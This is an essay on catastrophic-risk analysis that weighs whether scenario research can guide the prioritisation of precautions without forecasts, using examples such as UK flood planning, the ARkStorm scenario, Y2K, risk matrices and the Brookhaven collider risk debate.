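# Prioritisation and Prediction as Justifications for Catastrophic-Risk Analysis

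## Scenarios, forecasts and the meaning of risk

Catastrophic-risk analysis is the study of events that could kill large numbers of people or do lasting damage to societies, such as pandemics, nuclear wars, climate collapse or disasters involving artificial intelligence. Many of these events have never happened, so researchers work with written scenarios of them. Some researchers offer the scenarios as predictions, while others offer them only to help governments and funders decide which precautions deserve money and attention first. According to the prioritisation argument, this help is enough to justify the work, whether or not anyone can forecast the events.

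The British government publishes a National Risk Register, a catalogue of emergencies for planners. In one entry, *Coastal flooding*, the Cabinet Office describes a flood along the east coast of England. Forecasters see it coming five to seven days ahead, and severe warnings go out at least 24 hours before the water arrives. A large number of people leave their homes, many needing help to do so, and some people die. Water covers roads, railways, schools and hospitals, and the recovery takes more than two years.

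A planner can make three separate claims about this flood. The first is that it could happen. The second is that it has a particular probability, which the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) puts between 1 and 5 per cent over five years. The third is that temporary barriers, mobile pumps, more than a hundred specialist rescue teams on standby and shelter for evacuees would help if it did happen. Each claim depends on its own evidence. For example, an engineer can measure how fast a pump clears a flooded underpass without estimating how often the sea will flood it.

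A larger example comes from California, where estimates of the probability have varied considerably. For the *ARkStorm Scenario*, the United States Geological Survey and its partners designed a hypothetical series of winter storms based on those of 1861–62. They estimated that it would cost about $725 billion and force 1.5 million people to evacuate. They also noted that the geological record shows six storms worse than that of 1861–62 in the last 1,800 years, or roughly one every three centuries. UCLA's *Climate change makes catastrophic flood twice as likely* says that floods as large as the one in 1862 occurred every 100 to 200 years before warming. Huang and Swain (2022), in *Climate change is increasing the risk of a California megaflood*, found that warming had already doubled the likelihood of a storm that could cause catastrophic flooding, and KQED's *How Climate Change Is Escalating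 the Risk of a California Megaflood* reports their current estimate as 1 in 50 a year. Although these figures do not all describe the same size of storm, stored food and water, tested agreements between neighbouring fire services and early releases from reservoirs would help at any of these probabilities. It is harder to decide how much of each to provide at 1 in 300 and how much at 1 in 50.

A *scenario* is a description of events that could happen, with no claim that they will. A *forecast*, or prediction, is a statement of what will happen by a stated time, or of how probable an event is by then. The British figure of 1 to 5 per cent is therefore a forecast, even though the Cabinet Office describes its scenarios as "not a prediction of what is most likely to happen". This is consistent because officials first describe the worst plausible form of each risk (a "reasonable worst-case scenario"),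 which is by design not the typical outcome, and then estimate how likely that worst case is.

The probability of an event can change considerably with the period it covers. A "100-year flood", as the California State Assembly explains, has a 1 per cent chance of occurring each year, or about 26 per cent over a thirty-year mortgage. The Californian estimate of 1 in 50 a year comes to nearly 10 per cent over five years, which would put it one band higher on the British scale than the east-coast flood.

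*Mitigation* means any measure that makes an event less likely or less harmful, so a sea wall and an evacuation plan both count. The Society for Risk Analysis (2018), the field's professional body, defines the word about as broadly in its glossary. It reserves "prevention" for measures that remove the source of a danger or stop it from reaching anyone.

### Where a catastrophe begins

A *mass-casualty event* kills or injures more people than ordinary emergency services can cope with. The threshold depends on the services, so a coach crash may pass it in a district with one small hospital but fall well short of it in London. The UK government also uses fixed numbers. In its *National Risk Register 2025* (2025), the indicators for the top grade of impact, "catastrophic", include more than 1,000 deaths, more than 2,000 casualties or a cost in the tens of billions of pounds.

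A *global catastrophe* does severe harm across the world, but authors differ widely on how much harm qualifies. In the introduction to *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković left the threshold deliberately vague, saying that ten thousand deaths would be too few and ten million would be enough. *Global Catastrophic Risks 2016*, by Owen Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, sets it at the death of about a tenth of the world's population, or something comparable, which today means over 800 million people. The World Health Organization estimated that Covid-19 caused some 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, which meets the first threshold but falls far short of the second. A probability of "global catastrophe" therefore means little unless the reader knows which threshold it uses.

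An *existential catastrophe* is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) finds a definition limited to extinction too narrow, because it leaves out cases such as a nuclear war after which a small remnant lives at subsistence level for good, or a worldwide tyranny that never ends. One wider definition covers any event that destroys a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. Under that definition, nobody living just after a tyrant's takeover could be certain that it was an existential catastrophe, since the regime might fall in ten years. Other definitions avoid this problem because they are based on the loss of *expected* value, or of humanity's potential. Greaves suggests that these two are equivalent on the best reading of "potential". She also notes that some ethical views do not count early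 extinction as a great loss, and people who hold them would need a different standard.

### Risk as a set of triplets

Much of risk analysis takes its definition of risk from Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*. The two men were consultants who worked on the safety of nuclear power, and they wanted a definition that would stand up in public hearings. To analyse a risk, they wrote, is to answer three questions. What can happen? How likely is it? If it does happen, what are the consequences? Each answer gets a symbol: *s* for the scenario, *p* for its probability, *x* for the damage. One line of the analysis is a triplet, and the risk is the whole set of them:

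R = {⟨*sᵢ*, *pᵢ*, *xᵢ*⟩}, *i* = 1, 2, …, *N*

Here is such a set for an imaginary town behind a sea wall, with invented numbers.

| Scenario (*s*) | Probability in one year (*p*) | Damage (*x*) |
|---|---|---|
| Waves top the wall and flood the front streets | 0.02 | £5 million |
| A surge breaks the wall after a day's warning | 0.004 | £100 million |
| A surge breaks the wall at night, with no warning | 0.0005 | £2 billion |

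Damage can include more than money. *The Words of Risk Analysis* (Kaplan, 1997) lists a fire or explosion with a likelihood of 0.01 per cent and consequences of $100,000, two injuries, environmental problems and embarrassment.

Adding the probabilities from the bottom of the table upwards gives a 0.0045 chance that the town loses £100 million or more in a year, and a 0.0245 chance that it loses £5 million or more. Plotting these sums against the damage produces what Kaplan and Garrick call a risk curve. They insist that the curve is the risk, and that no single number can express it.

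The number that people most often use instead is the *expected loss*, the probability of an event multiplied by the harm it would do. For the surge at night:

0.0005 × £2 billion = £1 million a year

The other two lines add £400,000 and £100,000, for a total of £1.5 million. Two thirds of the town's expected loss therefore comes from an event that happens on average once in two thousand years, which is one reason why people interested in average losses study extreme events.

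Expected loss also does not show how severe a single event could be. A flood that did £10 million of damage once every ten years would have the same expected loss as the surge at night, but the town could pay for the smaller flood out of its reserves and would not survive the surge. Kaplan and Garrick therefore prefer to define risk as probability *and* consequence, not probability *times* consequence. Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, adds that an average cannot guide a decision-maker who gives extra weight to the worst outcomes. Expected loss is still useful as a first way to compare different dangers on one scale.

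In a footnote that bears directly on the prioritisation argument, Kaplan and Garrick (1981) define a *hazard* as the set of pairs ⟨*sᵢ*, *xᵢ*⟩ that remains when the probabilities are removed from the table. The ocean is a hazard to anyone who crosses it, but the risk is great in a rowboat and small in an ocean liner. In their vocabulary, a researcher who describes a disaster and its consequences without saying how likely it is has described a hazard but not yet a risk.

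### The scenarios that nobody listed

Kaplan later wrote a small *c*, for "complete", after the closing bracket of the set. He explained that an analyst wants all the possible scenarios, "or at least all the important ones". If the town's engineers forget that the river behind the town can flood too, every figure they draw from the table is too low, and the town spends the money on the sea wall.

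Critics of the *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975, an early attempt to calculate the risks of American nuclear power plants, objected that any list of scenarios is finite and that they were worried about the accident nobody had thought of. Kaplan and Garrick agreed that any list is finite, but answered that every alternative to building reactors also has unlisted scenarios, so having them cannot by itself count against one option. That reply is fair when the gaps in the lists are of similar size, but weaker when the choice is between a new technology and carrying on with a familiar one.

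Their second, more constructive proposal was to add a line to the table for "other" and give it a probability like any other line. There is always some evidence for this probability, because nothing in the "other" category has happened yet. If it had, it would be on the list by name. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, can then be used to turn that absence of events into an estimate.

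A longer record without unlisted events is stronger evidence that such events are rare. If they happened more often than about 3/*T* a year, the chance of seeing none in *T* years of operation would be less than 5 per cent. A thousand plant-years without one, pooled from many similar reactors, therefore make a frequency above 0.3 per cent a year hard to believe. Ten such years with a new technology do the same only for frequencies above 30 per cent a year, which is almost no reassurance. An analyst studying risks to the world as a whole cannot pool records in this way, because there are no similar worlds to observe.

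The damage from "other" scenarios is harder to estimate than their probability. Kaplan and Garrick give a procedure for the probability but none for the damage, and it is hard to see what one would be, since nobody can estimate the damage from an event that nobody has described. For a nuclear power station, one might use the worst release the reactor could physically produce as an upper bound, but for an engineered pathogen or a novel weapon the upper bound may be the death of everyone.

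Practitioners accept incomplete sets of scenarios. Paté-Cornell asks for a set as complete as knowledge of the problem allows, with broad classes of scenario instead of endless variants. British officials accept that no assessment can identify every risk, and they prepare for consequences that many emergencies share, such as mass casualties or the loss of essential services. They also list one "other" category as a separate risk. "Disease X" stands for a pandemic from a pathogen that nobody has yet identified, and the 2026 guide gives it a likelihood of 5 to 25 per cent over five years. Officials can at least reason from earlier pandemics. Even for floods, records of the most dangerous events are sparse. According to the UK government's *Estimating potential economic costs of flooding*, most places in England have no rare flood in their records, so analysts simulate the events they need.

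### Unknown odds and unknown outcomes

A table of triplets can be incomplete in two ways. It may list every outcome, but with probabilities that are unknown or disputed. The economist Frank Knight made this case famous in *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), where he used "risk" for situations with measurable odds, like those an insurer faces, and "uncertainty" for situations in which nobody can measure the odds. The table may also omit outcomes because nobody has imagined them. This is ignorance, and better statistics on the listed events will not remove it. The term *deep uncertainty* covers both cases, whether analysts cannot agree on the probabilities or cannot even list the possible outcomes.

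Kaplan and Garrick would have filled in the column. They distinguish frequency, which comes from repeated trials, from probability, which they take to express a state of knowledge. To fix the scale, they imagine a basket of a thousand numbered coupons. A probability of 0.632 means the degree of confidence someone has that a blind draw will produce number 632 or lower. The same person can then apply the scale to a horse race or to a reactor accident that has never occurred. They think probability is the only tool left when data are short. Such numbers are called *subjective probabilities*. The coupon example explains what a number means, but it does not show that anyone has good grounds for choosing one number over another. It also does not help with a missing row, apart from the "other" line.

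A researcher who writes a scenario of an unprecedented disaster usually has a description, *s*, and some estimate of the damage, *x*. The probability, *p*, is contested or absent, and the list of scenarios is certainly incomplete. A government with a fixed budget must still choose among precautions such as a higher sea wall and a stockpile of vaccines. If it can do so from scenarios and consequences alone, the prioritisation argument succeeds without any forecast. Otherwise, the argument's defenders must explain how much information about probability the choice requires and how precise it must be.

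## The argument that a scenario need not be a forecast

In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that reviews climate science, published forty scenarios of greenhouse-gas emissions in the 21st century and declined to say how likely any of them was. Other scientists wanted probabilities. Grubler and Nakicenovic, who had both worked on the scenarios, replied in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate* (2001) that researchers should study all the potential outcomes instead of guessing which is most likely. Beard and Hobson take a similar view of research on catastrophes in *An Anthology of Global Risk* (2024). People often ask them what to worry about most, but they prefer methods that avoid the question by exploring many possible futures.

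The reasoning behind this preference has three premises:

1. Governments and funders have limited resources and must divide them among dangers before any of the dangers strikes.
2. They will divide them better if they know how each event would unfold and what would interrupt it.
3. Scenarios supply that knowledge without anyone having to say whether or when the event will occur.

Therefore the analysis is worth doing even if it forecasts nothing.

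How useful a scenario is depends on the choice being made. A description of how a flood would unfold helps a great deal when a planner with a flood budget has to choose between pumps and a higher sea wall. It helps less when a finance minister has to choose between floods and pandemics, because the minister also needs some idea of how the two dangers compare in likelihood, which the description does not contain. The first premise is about the minister's problem, but the knowledge in the second and third premises is most useful for the planner's.

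### Four uses of a scenario

Defenders of scenarios often fail to distinguish between four uses: preparing a response, testing an existing plan, finding measures that help against many dangers, and ranking dangers against each other. These uses differ in how much they depend on how likely a scenario is.

New York's subway is an example of preparing a response. From 1995 onwards, studies for the state and city governments described how a hurricane's storm surge would flood the transport system, and later studies simulated specific hypothetical storms. *Storylines* (Shepherd, Boyd and colleagues, 2018) uses the term "storylines" for such physically self-consistent accounts of past or plausible future events, with no probability attached. Before Hurricane Sandy arrived in 2012, the transit authority removed signal equipment from the tunnels likely to flood. Most of the subway was running again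 within a week, when it might otherwise have taken a month. To make this plan, staff had to know which tunnels a surge would fill, but not how often surges come. An ordinary weather forecast a few days ahead was enough to trigger the plan.

Testing a plan also starts by assuming that the event has happened. *Differential Fiscal Performances of Plausible Disaster Events* applies storylines of plausible disasters to the public finances of Caribbean and Central American governments to see how they would fare. If a government would run out of money halfway through its recovery, its plan has a gap, however rare the hurricane. The hurricane's probability does matter in deciding whether the gap is worth the cost of closing.

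An analyst can look for measures that help in many different futures by reversing the usual order of work. Lempert, Nakicenovic and colleagues (2004), in *Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers*, call the usual order "predict-then-act", in which experts agree on probabilities and then rank policies by their expected results. In the alternative, analysts begin with a policy and run it through thousands of simulated futures. They pick out the runs where the policy did badly, find out what those runs have in common, and look for a cheap way to hedge against it. They consider probability only at the end, when they ask how likely the bad futures would have to be for another policy to be the better choice.

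The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe* points out that if an action reduces a risk and has no downside, it is a good one whatever the size of the risk. Few actions have no downside, however, because nearly every precaution uses money or staff that could have gone elsewhere.

To rank dangers, a planner needs a view on how their probabilities compare, but doesn't need to know any of them exactly. Suppose that one disaster would kill ten times as many people as another, and that the same sum would halve either death toll. The money should go to the larger disaster unless the smaller one is more than ten times as likely.

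### One remedy for three dangers

*Classifying Global Catastrophic Risks* (Avin, Wintle and colleagues, 2018), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, sorts scenarios in a way that shows both what a planner can learn without probabilities and the limits of that knowledge. It divides a catastrophe into three parts: a critical system that fails, a mechanism that spreads the harm around the world, and a failure to prevent or mitigate either of these. An asteroid strike, for instance, becomes a global catastrophe if nobody has the technology to deflect the asteroid, dust from the impact spreads through the atmosphere, and the dust blocks sunlight for so long that the world's food system fails.

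The same breakdown works for very different events. Avin and colleagues apply its first two parts to eight scenarios, including pandemics, ecosystem collapse and weaponised artificial intelligence. An asteroid strike, a volcanic super-eruption and a nuclear war have unrelated causes, but all three could darken the sky and ruin harvests. A planner who studied them separately might consider deflecting asteroids for one and nuclear disarmament for another. A planner who compared them could also see that developing ways to produce food without sunlight would help after any of the three, without knowing how likely they are.

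This does not mean the planner should fund the food first. Avin and colleagues acknowledge that a measure's relevance to several risks does not automatically make it a higher priority, since probability, effectiveness and cost also matter. Three causes of darkness could together be less likely than one bad pandemic. If nuclear war accounted for most of the danger, disarmament might be the better investment, because it would prevent the blasts and radiation as well as the famine.

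The classification is also less developed on prevention than on the other two parts. A pandemic that began because governments neglected animal disease monitoring would damage the same systems and spread in the same ways as one that began with a laboratory accident. The two therefore occupy the same place in the table, even though the precautions against them are quite different. The authors describe how a third dimension would separate such cases, but they leave it unfilled because it would divide every scenario into many finer ones.

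Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, divide a catastrophe by stages instead. People can prevent it from starting, respond before it reaches a global scale, or be resilient enough that it does not reach everyone. If an event must get past all three defences to cause extinction, its probability of doing so is a product:

*P*(extinction) = *P*(starts) × *P*(becomes global, if it starts) × *P*(reaches everyone, if it becomes global)

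Halving any one of the three factors halves the probability of extinction, whatever the other two are. A planner can therefore prefer a measure that halves the chance of global spread to an equally expensive one that cuts the chance of an outbreak by a quarter, without knowing how likely extinction is. But this works only for measures against the same danger. To compare a pandemic measure with one against nuclear war, the planner needs to know something about how likely each danger is to cause extinction.

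### Objections to the premises

A critic of the first premise could argue that a government need not divide its money in advance, because it could keep a reserve and spend it on whichever disaster arrives. This is sensible for many dangers and avoids paying for precautions against events that never come, although holding a reserve is itself one way of dividing the money. A reserve fails when the harm cannot be undone or happens faster than the money can be put to use, as when a vaccine factory is needed within a week. Avin and colleagues argue that some threats from new technologies would leave little time to react and no second chance. Scenarios can help distinguish the dangers a reserve can handle from those it cannot, because they describe how fast an event moves and which losses are permanent.

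A more awkward objection to the second premise is that detailed knowledge of a few events may make the division worse. Planners may give too much to the danger they have read most about, and writers do not choose their subjects at random. In *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, Beard and Torres (2024) recall Nick Bostrom's warning about a "good-story bias", in which people dismiss a boring scenario as far-fetched because nobody has made an exciting story out of it. One remedy is to generate scenarios systematically. Researchers can use a table like that of Avin and colleagues to examine combinations of failing systems and spreading mechanisms that no novelist would choose. The resulting set will still be incomplete, but the second premise requires only a reasonably balanced set, which a single vivid scenario does not provide.

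One objection to the third premise is that the analysis still relies on a probability but leaves it unstated. A researcher who picks one scenario out of thousands has already judged it likely enough to deserve attention, and readers then add odds of their own. Lempert and colleagues report this worry among climate scientists, some of whom feared that decision-makers without expert estimates would make politically motivated ones. Lempert and colleagues answer that analysts can state the few probabilities on which a choice depends and leave the rest open. They accept that this still involves personal judgement, because someone chooses the models, the range of inputs and the policies to compare. They suggest that critical readers ask which plausible cases the analysts neglected that would make the favoured policy fail.

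This argument weakens the third premise but does not refute it. Someone who writes a scenario can leave out the date and the exact odds, but still has to believe that the event is likely enough to matter to planners.

### Warnings that prevent what they warn of

If engineers warn that a dam will burst and its owner repairs it, the dam stands and the engineers look like alarmists. The prioritisation argument seems well suited to such cases, because under it the merit of a warning does not depend on whether the disaster happened. However, it is difficult to say how warnings should be judged instead.

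The most expensive example is the year-2000 computer fault (Y2K, or the millennium bug). Many programs stored years as two digits and would have read 2000 as 1900. By the late 1990s people feared that power supplies, banks and air traffic control would fail at midnight on 31 December 1999. Thomas (2017), in *What Really Happened in Y2K?*, puts the worldwide cost of checks and repairs at between $300 billion and $500 billion, though he thinks the evidence for this estimate is poor. There were scattered faults that night but no catastrophe. Microsoft presented the "non-event" as evidence that the money had been well spent.

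That inference is weak because a quiet New Year was likely whether the repairs had removed a serious danger or there had never been one. Tests from before the date and the experience of places that made few repairs are much more informative.

Thomas, who led international year-2000 work at the consultancy Deloitte, relies mainly on the tests. When a Swedish nuclear operator set its reactor's computers forward to 1 January 2000, they shut the reactor down. The British Ministry of Defence found a fault that would have stopped its Rapier anti-aircraft missiles from firing. Some errors still got through. A program used at nine hospitals miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, and more than 150 of them received wrong Down's syndrome test results.

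The economist John Quiggin looks instead at places that did little, and argues in *The Y2K scare* (2005) that most of the money was wasted. Italy's official year-2000 body did not meet until February 1999, and repairs there covered only critical systems. Many small firms and schools elsewhere had not prepared either. They had few problems, if any. Quiggin also points to 1999, when many organisations were already processing dates in 2000. The consultancy Gartner had expected 35 per cent of all failures to occur in 1999, which implied about twice as many in 2000. Because no critical systems were reported to have failed in 1999, he thinks the best estimate for 2000 was zero.

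Thomas replies that the late starters benefited from everyone else's work. Suppliers had already corrected their products, and new software tools had cut the cost of repairs to a few pennies per line of code, from an early estimate of $1 to $2. Italy had also prepared, and he cites an index that puts its spending in 1999 at $97 per telephone line, compared with $195 in the United States. Since American organisations had started earlier, a single year's figures probably make the two countries look more alike than they were. The CFO's *Y2K aftermath* (2000) adds that developing countries depended less on technology. Quiggin finds this plausible for very poor countries but absurd for Italy, and asks why Australia did not copy the Italians if waiting was so cheap. Waiting might have been good advice for Australia, but it could not have worked for every country at once.

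Quiggin and Thomas disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Quiggin wanted a vigorous effort on critical systems and "fix on failure" for the rest, while Thomas accepts that suppliers and consultants exaggerated the threat. They disagree mostly about how much checking should have been done, which depended on how often devices would fail. According to the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), the expected failure rate for embedded chips, the small processors inside equipment such as lifts and pumps, fell from 2–3 per cent in early 1999 to 0.001 per cent in the last quarter of that year. Thomas mentions an oil company with 40,000 microprocessors on its offshore platforms. The company would have expected 800 failures at a rate of 2 per cent, and fewer than one at 0.001 per cent.

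The scenario of failing chips was the same at both rates. Engineers could learn from it what a failure would look like, but not whether to inspect every device or only the most dangerous ones. The Senate committee still judged that the United States had been right to spend about $100 billion, given what people knew in 1998 and early 1999. It is fair to judge the decision by what people knew at the time, but that does not show that the spending was well directed.

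A serious evaluation might have settled more of the dispute. Computerworld's *Congress* (2000) reports that a House subcommittee called the federal spending justified without really knowing whether some of it had been wasted, and that it took companies' heavy spending as a sign that the problem required it. Years later, Slate's *Was Y2K a waste* found that no government, private or academic body had investigated the matter since the Senate's report. In *Y2K*, a retrospective after 25 years, Quiggin observes that hardly anyone has changed their mind.

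### Success and failure without accuracy

A defence that leaves out accuracy can become impossible to refute, because its supporters can say the warning was right if the disaster happens and that it worked if the disaster does not. Quiggin describes how this affected officials preparing for the Y2K bug. Those who recommended comprehensive repairs could credit the repairs if nothing went wrong, whereas those who recommended less would have taken the blame for any failure. Researchers who say they are not forecasting should therefore state beforehand what would count against their work.

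One way to judge a scenario exercise is to count the gaps it exposes. By this criterion, an exercise fails if it finds only weaknesses that the planners already knew about. In 1997 the car maker Chrysler set the clocks at one of its plants to 31 December 1999, and the security system would not let anyone in or out. Thomas reports that the food company Kraft tested 832 industrial controllers and found that about 83 used dates and about three of those had a fault. Kraft's figures are more useful than Chrysler's story because they include the devices that worked, so a manager can use the fault rate of about 0.4 per cent to judge whether to keep looking.

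Planners can also check whether the resulting measures work, often without waiting for the disaster. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem lists revised local disaster plans and better-tested emergency systems among the benefits of the year-2000 effort. Drills or later emergencies could confirm or refute such a claim. New York's removal of its signal equipment was tested in a real storm and worked.

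The remaining criterion is whether the studies changed how anyone spent money, and the same New York studies did badly on it. The 1995 report correctly identified the South Ferry subway station as being at high risk of flooding, but in 2009 the city opened a new station next to the old one, at essentially the same elevation, for about $550 million and without substantial flood defences. Sandy flooded the new station, and according to Shepherd and colleagues it did not reopen until 2017, after repairs that cost about as much as the original construction.

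The year-2000 warnings redirected hundreds of billions of dollars, and much of that money may have been wasted. A change in spending is therefore a success only if the money does more good in its new use than in its old one. If the old use was protection against another danger, nobody can establish that without comparing how likely the two dangers are.

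## How much probability a ranking of dangers needs

Planners can often compare two dangers without a good forecast of either. How good their estimates must be depends on what else they know, as a simple formula for the value of a precaution makes clear:

value = (*p* × *H* × *r*) ÷ *c*

Here *p* is the probability that the event happens in a given year, *H* is the harm it would do without the precaution, *r* is the share of that harm the precaution would avert, and *c* is the precaution's yearly cost. If harm is measured in deaths and cost in pounds, the value is the number of lives a planner can expect to save per pound. In Slate, Mueller and Stewart apply the same reasoning to a dangerous bend in a road. Warning signs would make an accident less likely and a crash barrier would make it less harmful, and either effect counts towards *r*.

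A detailed scenario helps planners estimate *H* and *r*, because it describes whom the event would harm and what might have protected them. Engineers and accountants can estimate the cost. The third premise of the prioritisation argument is that planners do not need *p*.

### Two dangers and a threshold

Suppose that danger A would kill 10 million people and has an annual probability of between 0.1 and 1 per cent. A programme against it would avert 10 per cent of the deaths. Danger B would kill 100,000 people and has an annual probability of between 1 and 5 per cent. A programme against B costs the same and would avert half of the deaths. The government can afford only one programme.

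Danger A has a 0.1% to 1% chance of happening each year. If it happened, its programme would save a million lives, so the programme saves an expected 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year. Danger B has a 1% to 5% chance each year, and its programme would save 50,000 lives if B happened, which is an expected 500 to 2,500 lives a year. The two ranges overlap, so either danger could rank higher.

Since A's programme would save twenty times as many lives in its disaster as B's would in its own, it is the better choice whenever A is more than a twentieth as likely as B:

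*p*(A) > *p*(B) ÷ 20

| B's probability in one year | A's programme is better if A's probability is above |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.05% |
| 2% | 0.10% |
| 3% | 0.15% |
| 5% | 0.25% |

The figures on the right are *break-even probabilities*. If B's probability is 3 per cent, the planner has to decide only whether A is more likely than 0.15 per cent a year, or about once in 670 years. Two experts who put A at 0.3 and 0.9 per cent disagree by a factor of three but should recommend the same programme. If B's probability is 1 per cent, nobody needs to narrow down A's probability, because A's whole range lies above the threshold.

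A ranking therefore requires comparing a probability with a threshold, which is less demanding than making a forecast. The third premise is still too strong as it stands, because a planner needs some reason to place A above or below the threshold.

A wrong choice near the threshold loses relatively few expected lives. With B at 3 per cent and A at 0.14 per cent, a planner who chose A's programme would save 1,400 expected lives a year instead of 1,500. Doubts about *r* can matter as much as doubts about *p*. If the programme against A averted only 2 per cent of the deaths, the threshold would rise from 0.15 to 0.75 per cent. Scenario research can reduce doubts about *r*, a benefit that doesn't depend on forecasting.

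The same method works for a single precaution weighed against its own cost. The break-even probability is then *c* ÷ (*H* × *r*), with the harm measured in money. *Reason* reports a talk in which the American judge Richard Posner used a similar calculation to infer a probability from government spending. He priced a bioterrorist attack that killed 100 million Americans at $1 quadrillion. The federal government was spending $2 billion a year on research to avoid such an attack, which implied a probability of 1 in 500,000 a year. Posner thought the real probability was much higher. But his calculation leaves out *r*, so it assumes the research would prevent all of the harm. If the research would avert only 1 per cent of the harm, the break-even probability would be a hundred times higher, at 1 in 5,000 a year.

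### Ranking by harm alone or on a grid

Ranking dangers by harm alone always puts A before B, because A would kill a hundred times as many people. But if A's probability is 0.1 per cent and B's is 5 per cent, the programme against B saves two and a half times as many expected lives. Planners who distrust probabilities may still be tempted to rank by harm alone, and the Royal Academy of Engineering has advised the British government to give likelihood less weight.

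A more common compromise is the *risk matrix*, a grid with bands of likelihood on one side and bands of impact on the other. Each cell has a colour or label, such as green for low priority and red for high. Organisations use these grids for everything from road building to terrorism. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) examined their mathematics and found that a typical grid can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps less than 10 per cent. It may give the other pairs the same rating even when the hazards differ greatly in size, or put them in the wrong order.

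A small risk grid can rank dangers in the wrong order. One such grid has two bands of likelihood, divided at 1 per cent a year, and two bands of impact, divided at 1,000 deaths. It is green where likelihood and impact are both low, red where both are high and amber elsewhere.

| Hazard | Probability in one year | Deaths | Colour | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.9% | 900 | Green | 8.1 |
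| Y | 0.01% | 2,000 | Amber | 0.2 |

A planner who followed the colours would deal with Y first, although X's expected toll is forty times as high.

Moving the dividing lines would correct this case but create others like it. On a chart of probability against severity, events with the same expected loss lie along a downward-sloping curve, because a rarer event has to be worse to match a more common one. The cells have vertical and horizontal edges, so these curves cut across them. Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains that if every red risk must be larger than every green one, no red cell may share an edge with a green cell, so the grid needs at least three colours. With two further consistency conditions, a three-by-three grid can have only one pattern: green along the left column and the bottom row, red in the top right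 corner and yellow everywhere else.

This pattern is awkward for anyone who studies catastrophes, because the bottom row, which holds the least likely events, is all green. Even the cell for the most severe harm is green, because the lowest band of likelihood starts at zero and some events in that cell therefore have almost no expected loss. Others in the cell could have a larger expected loss than some yellow risks, but every event in the cell gets the same colour.

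Grids do worst when rare events are severe and common ones are mild, which is the usual situation with disasters. Cox showed that decisions based on them can then be worse than random. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, looked for this problem in Canadian data on twelve infections transmissible by blood transfusion. The more severe infections were indeed rarer. Risks in the "low" category differed by a factor of a thousand, but the categories put none of the twelve infections in the wrong order. Errors appeared only when the researchers generated extra cases from the trend in the data. Two of these came out as "medium" with risk scores of 0.21 and 0.50, while a real virus in the "low" category had an estimated score of 10. Vatanpour and colleagues concluded that grids should inform decisions but not drive them. That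 seems fair, because a grid can start a discussion, but even a perfect one would rank dangers rather than precautions, since it omits *r* and *c*, which a budget also needs.

### Small probabilities of very large harms

People unused to multiplying by *H* can easily misjudge a very small probability. In 1999 physicists were preparing to start a new particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State, and some people had heard that it might destroy the Earth. In the scenario physicists examined most closely, collisions would create a "killer strangelet", a hypothetical speck of matter that would fuse with ordinary atomic nuclei and grow until it consumed the planet.

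Two groups of physicists gave theoretical reasons why this could not happen, and also looked for evidence that did not rely on those reasons alone. Cosmic rays have been causing similar collisions in space for billions of years, yet the Moon is still there and stars do not explode at an unexpected rate. One group used the evidence from stars to calculate that the probability of catastrophe over the collider's ten years of operation was below 1 in 50 million. The other group's figures, based on the Moon, went as high as 1 in 100,000 on the most cautious assumptions.

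Commentators called such figures reassuring. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, a paper that the physicist first circulated in 2000, multiplied them by the world's population, which was then about 6 billion:

2 × 10⁻⁸ × 6,000,000,000 = 120 deaths

The most cautious figure gave 60,000 deaths. Kent argued that no government would have approved the collider if it had been certain to kill exactly 120 people. If a society is averse to risk, as is usually assumed, a small chance of killing everyone is at least as bad as a certain loss of life equal to the expected number of deaths.

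Kent stressed that the physicists' figures were upper bounds, not estimates. The true probability could be far below the bound, and if current theory is right it is zero. But he argued that if people would refuse to go ahead knowing that the probability was 1 in 50 million, then knowing only that it is no higher than 1 in 50 million should not satisfy them. They would need a smaller upper bound or an independent argument, such as the one from current theory.

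Some of the physicists had also misread their own results. The group with the lower bound wrote that the collider could safely run for 500 million years. If the risk equalled the bound, however, running it for that long, or fifty million successive ten-year runs, would be expected to produce one catastrophe. The other group first described a bound of 1 in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent criticised its reassuring descriptions, the group withdrew them and declined to say what level of risk would be acceptable.

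Kent based his proposed standard on British rules for radioactive waste. Those rules treated a risk above one in a million a year of killing about five people as unacceptable. Killing the whole population would be about a billion times worse, so he argued that the probability of that should be far below 10⁻¹⁵ a year. With future generations included, he put the loss at roughly 10¹⁷ lives and the limit at 10⁻²² a year.

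Kent accepted that a limit of 10⁻¹⁵ might be too strict once the experiment's benefits were counted, since basic research could one day save many lives. But anyone who argues this way is saying that the risk is worth taking, whereas the public had heard that it was negligible. It is also hard to see how anyone could show that a probability is below 10⁻²² when the chance of a mistake in the calculation must be much greater. Kent thought it might be impossible to find arguments that justify the necessary confidence.

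Other physicists and administrators discussed an "asteroid test", under which an artificial risk of extinction is acceptable if it is smaller than the natural risk from asteroids. Kent put that risk at 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ a year. The test did not persuade him, because an industry that killed 10,000 people a year could not excuse itself by pointing out how many people die of natural causes.

The asteroid is also a useful check on rankings by harm alone. Its expected toll among the 6 billion people then alive was between 6 and 60 deaths a year, compared with 1,000 to 5,000 for danger B in the earlier example. If the 10¹⁷ future lives count, the asteroid's expected toll rises to at least 100 million a year and it ranks above danger B. This change comes entirely from a moral judgement about what belongs in *H*, not from new information about probability.

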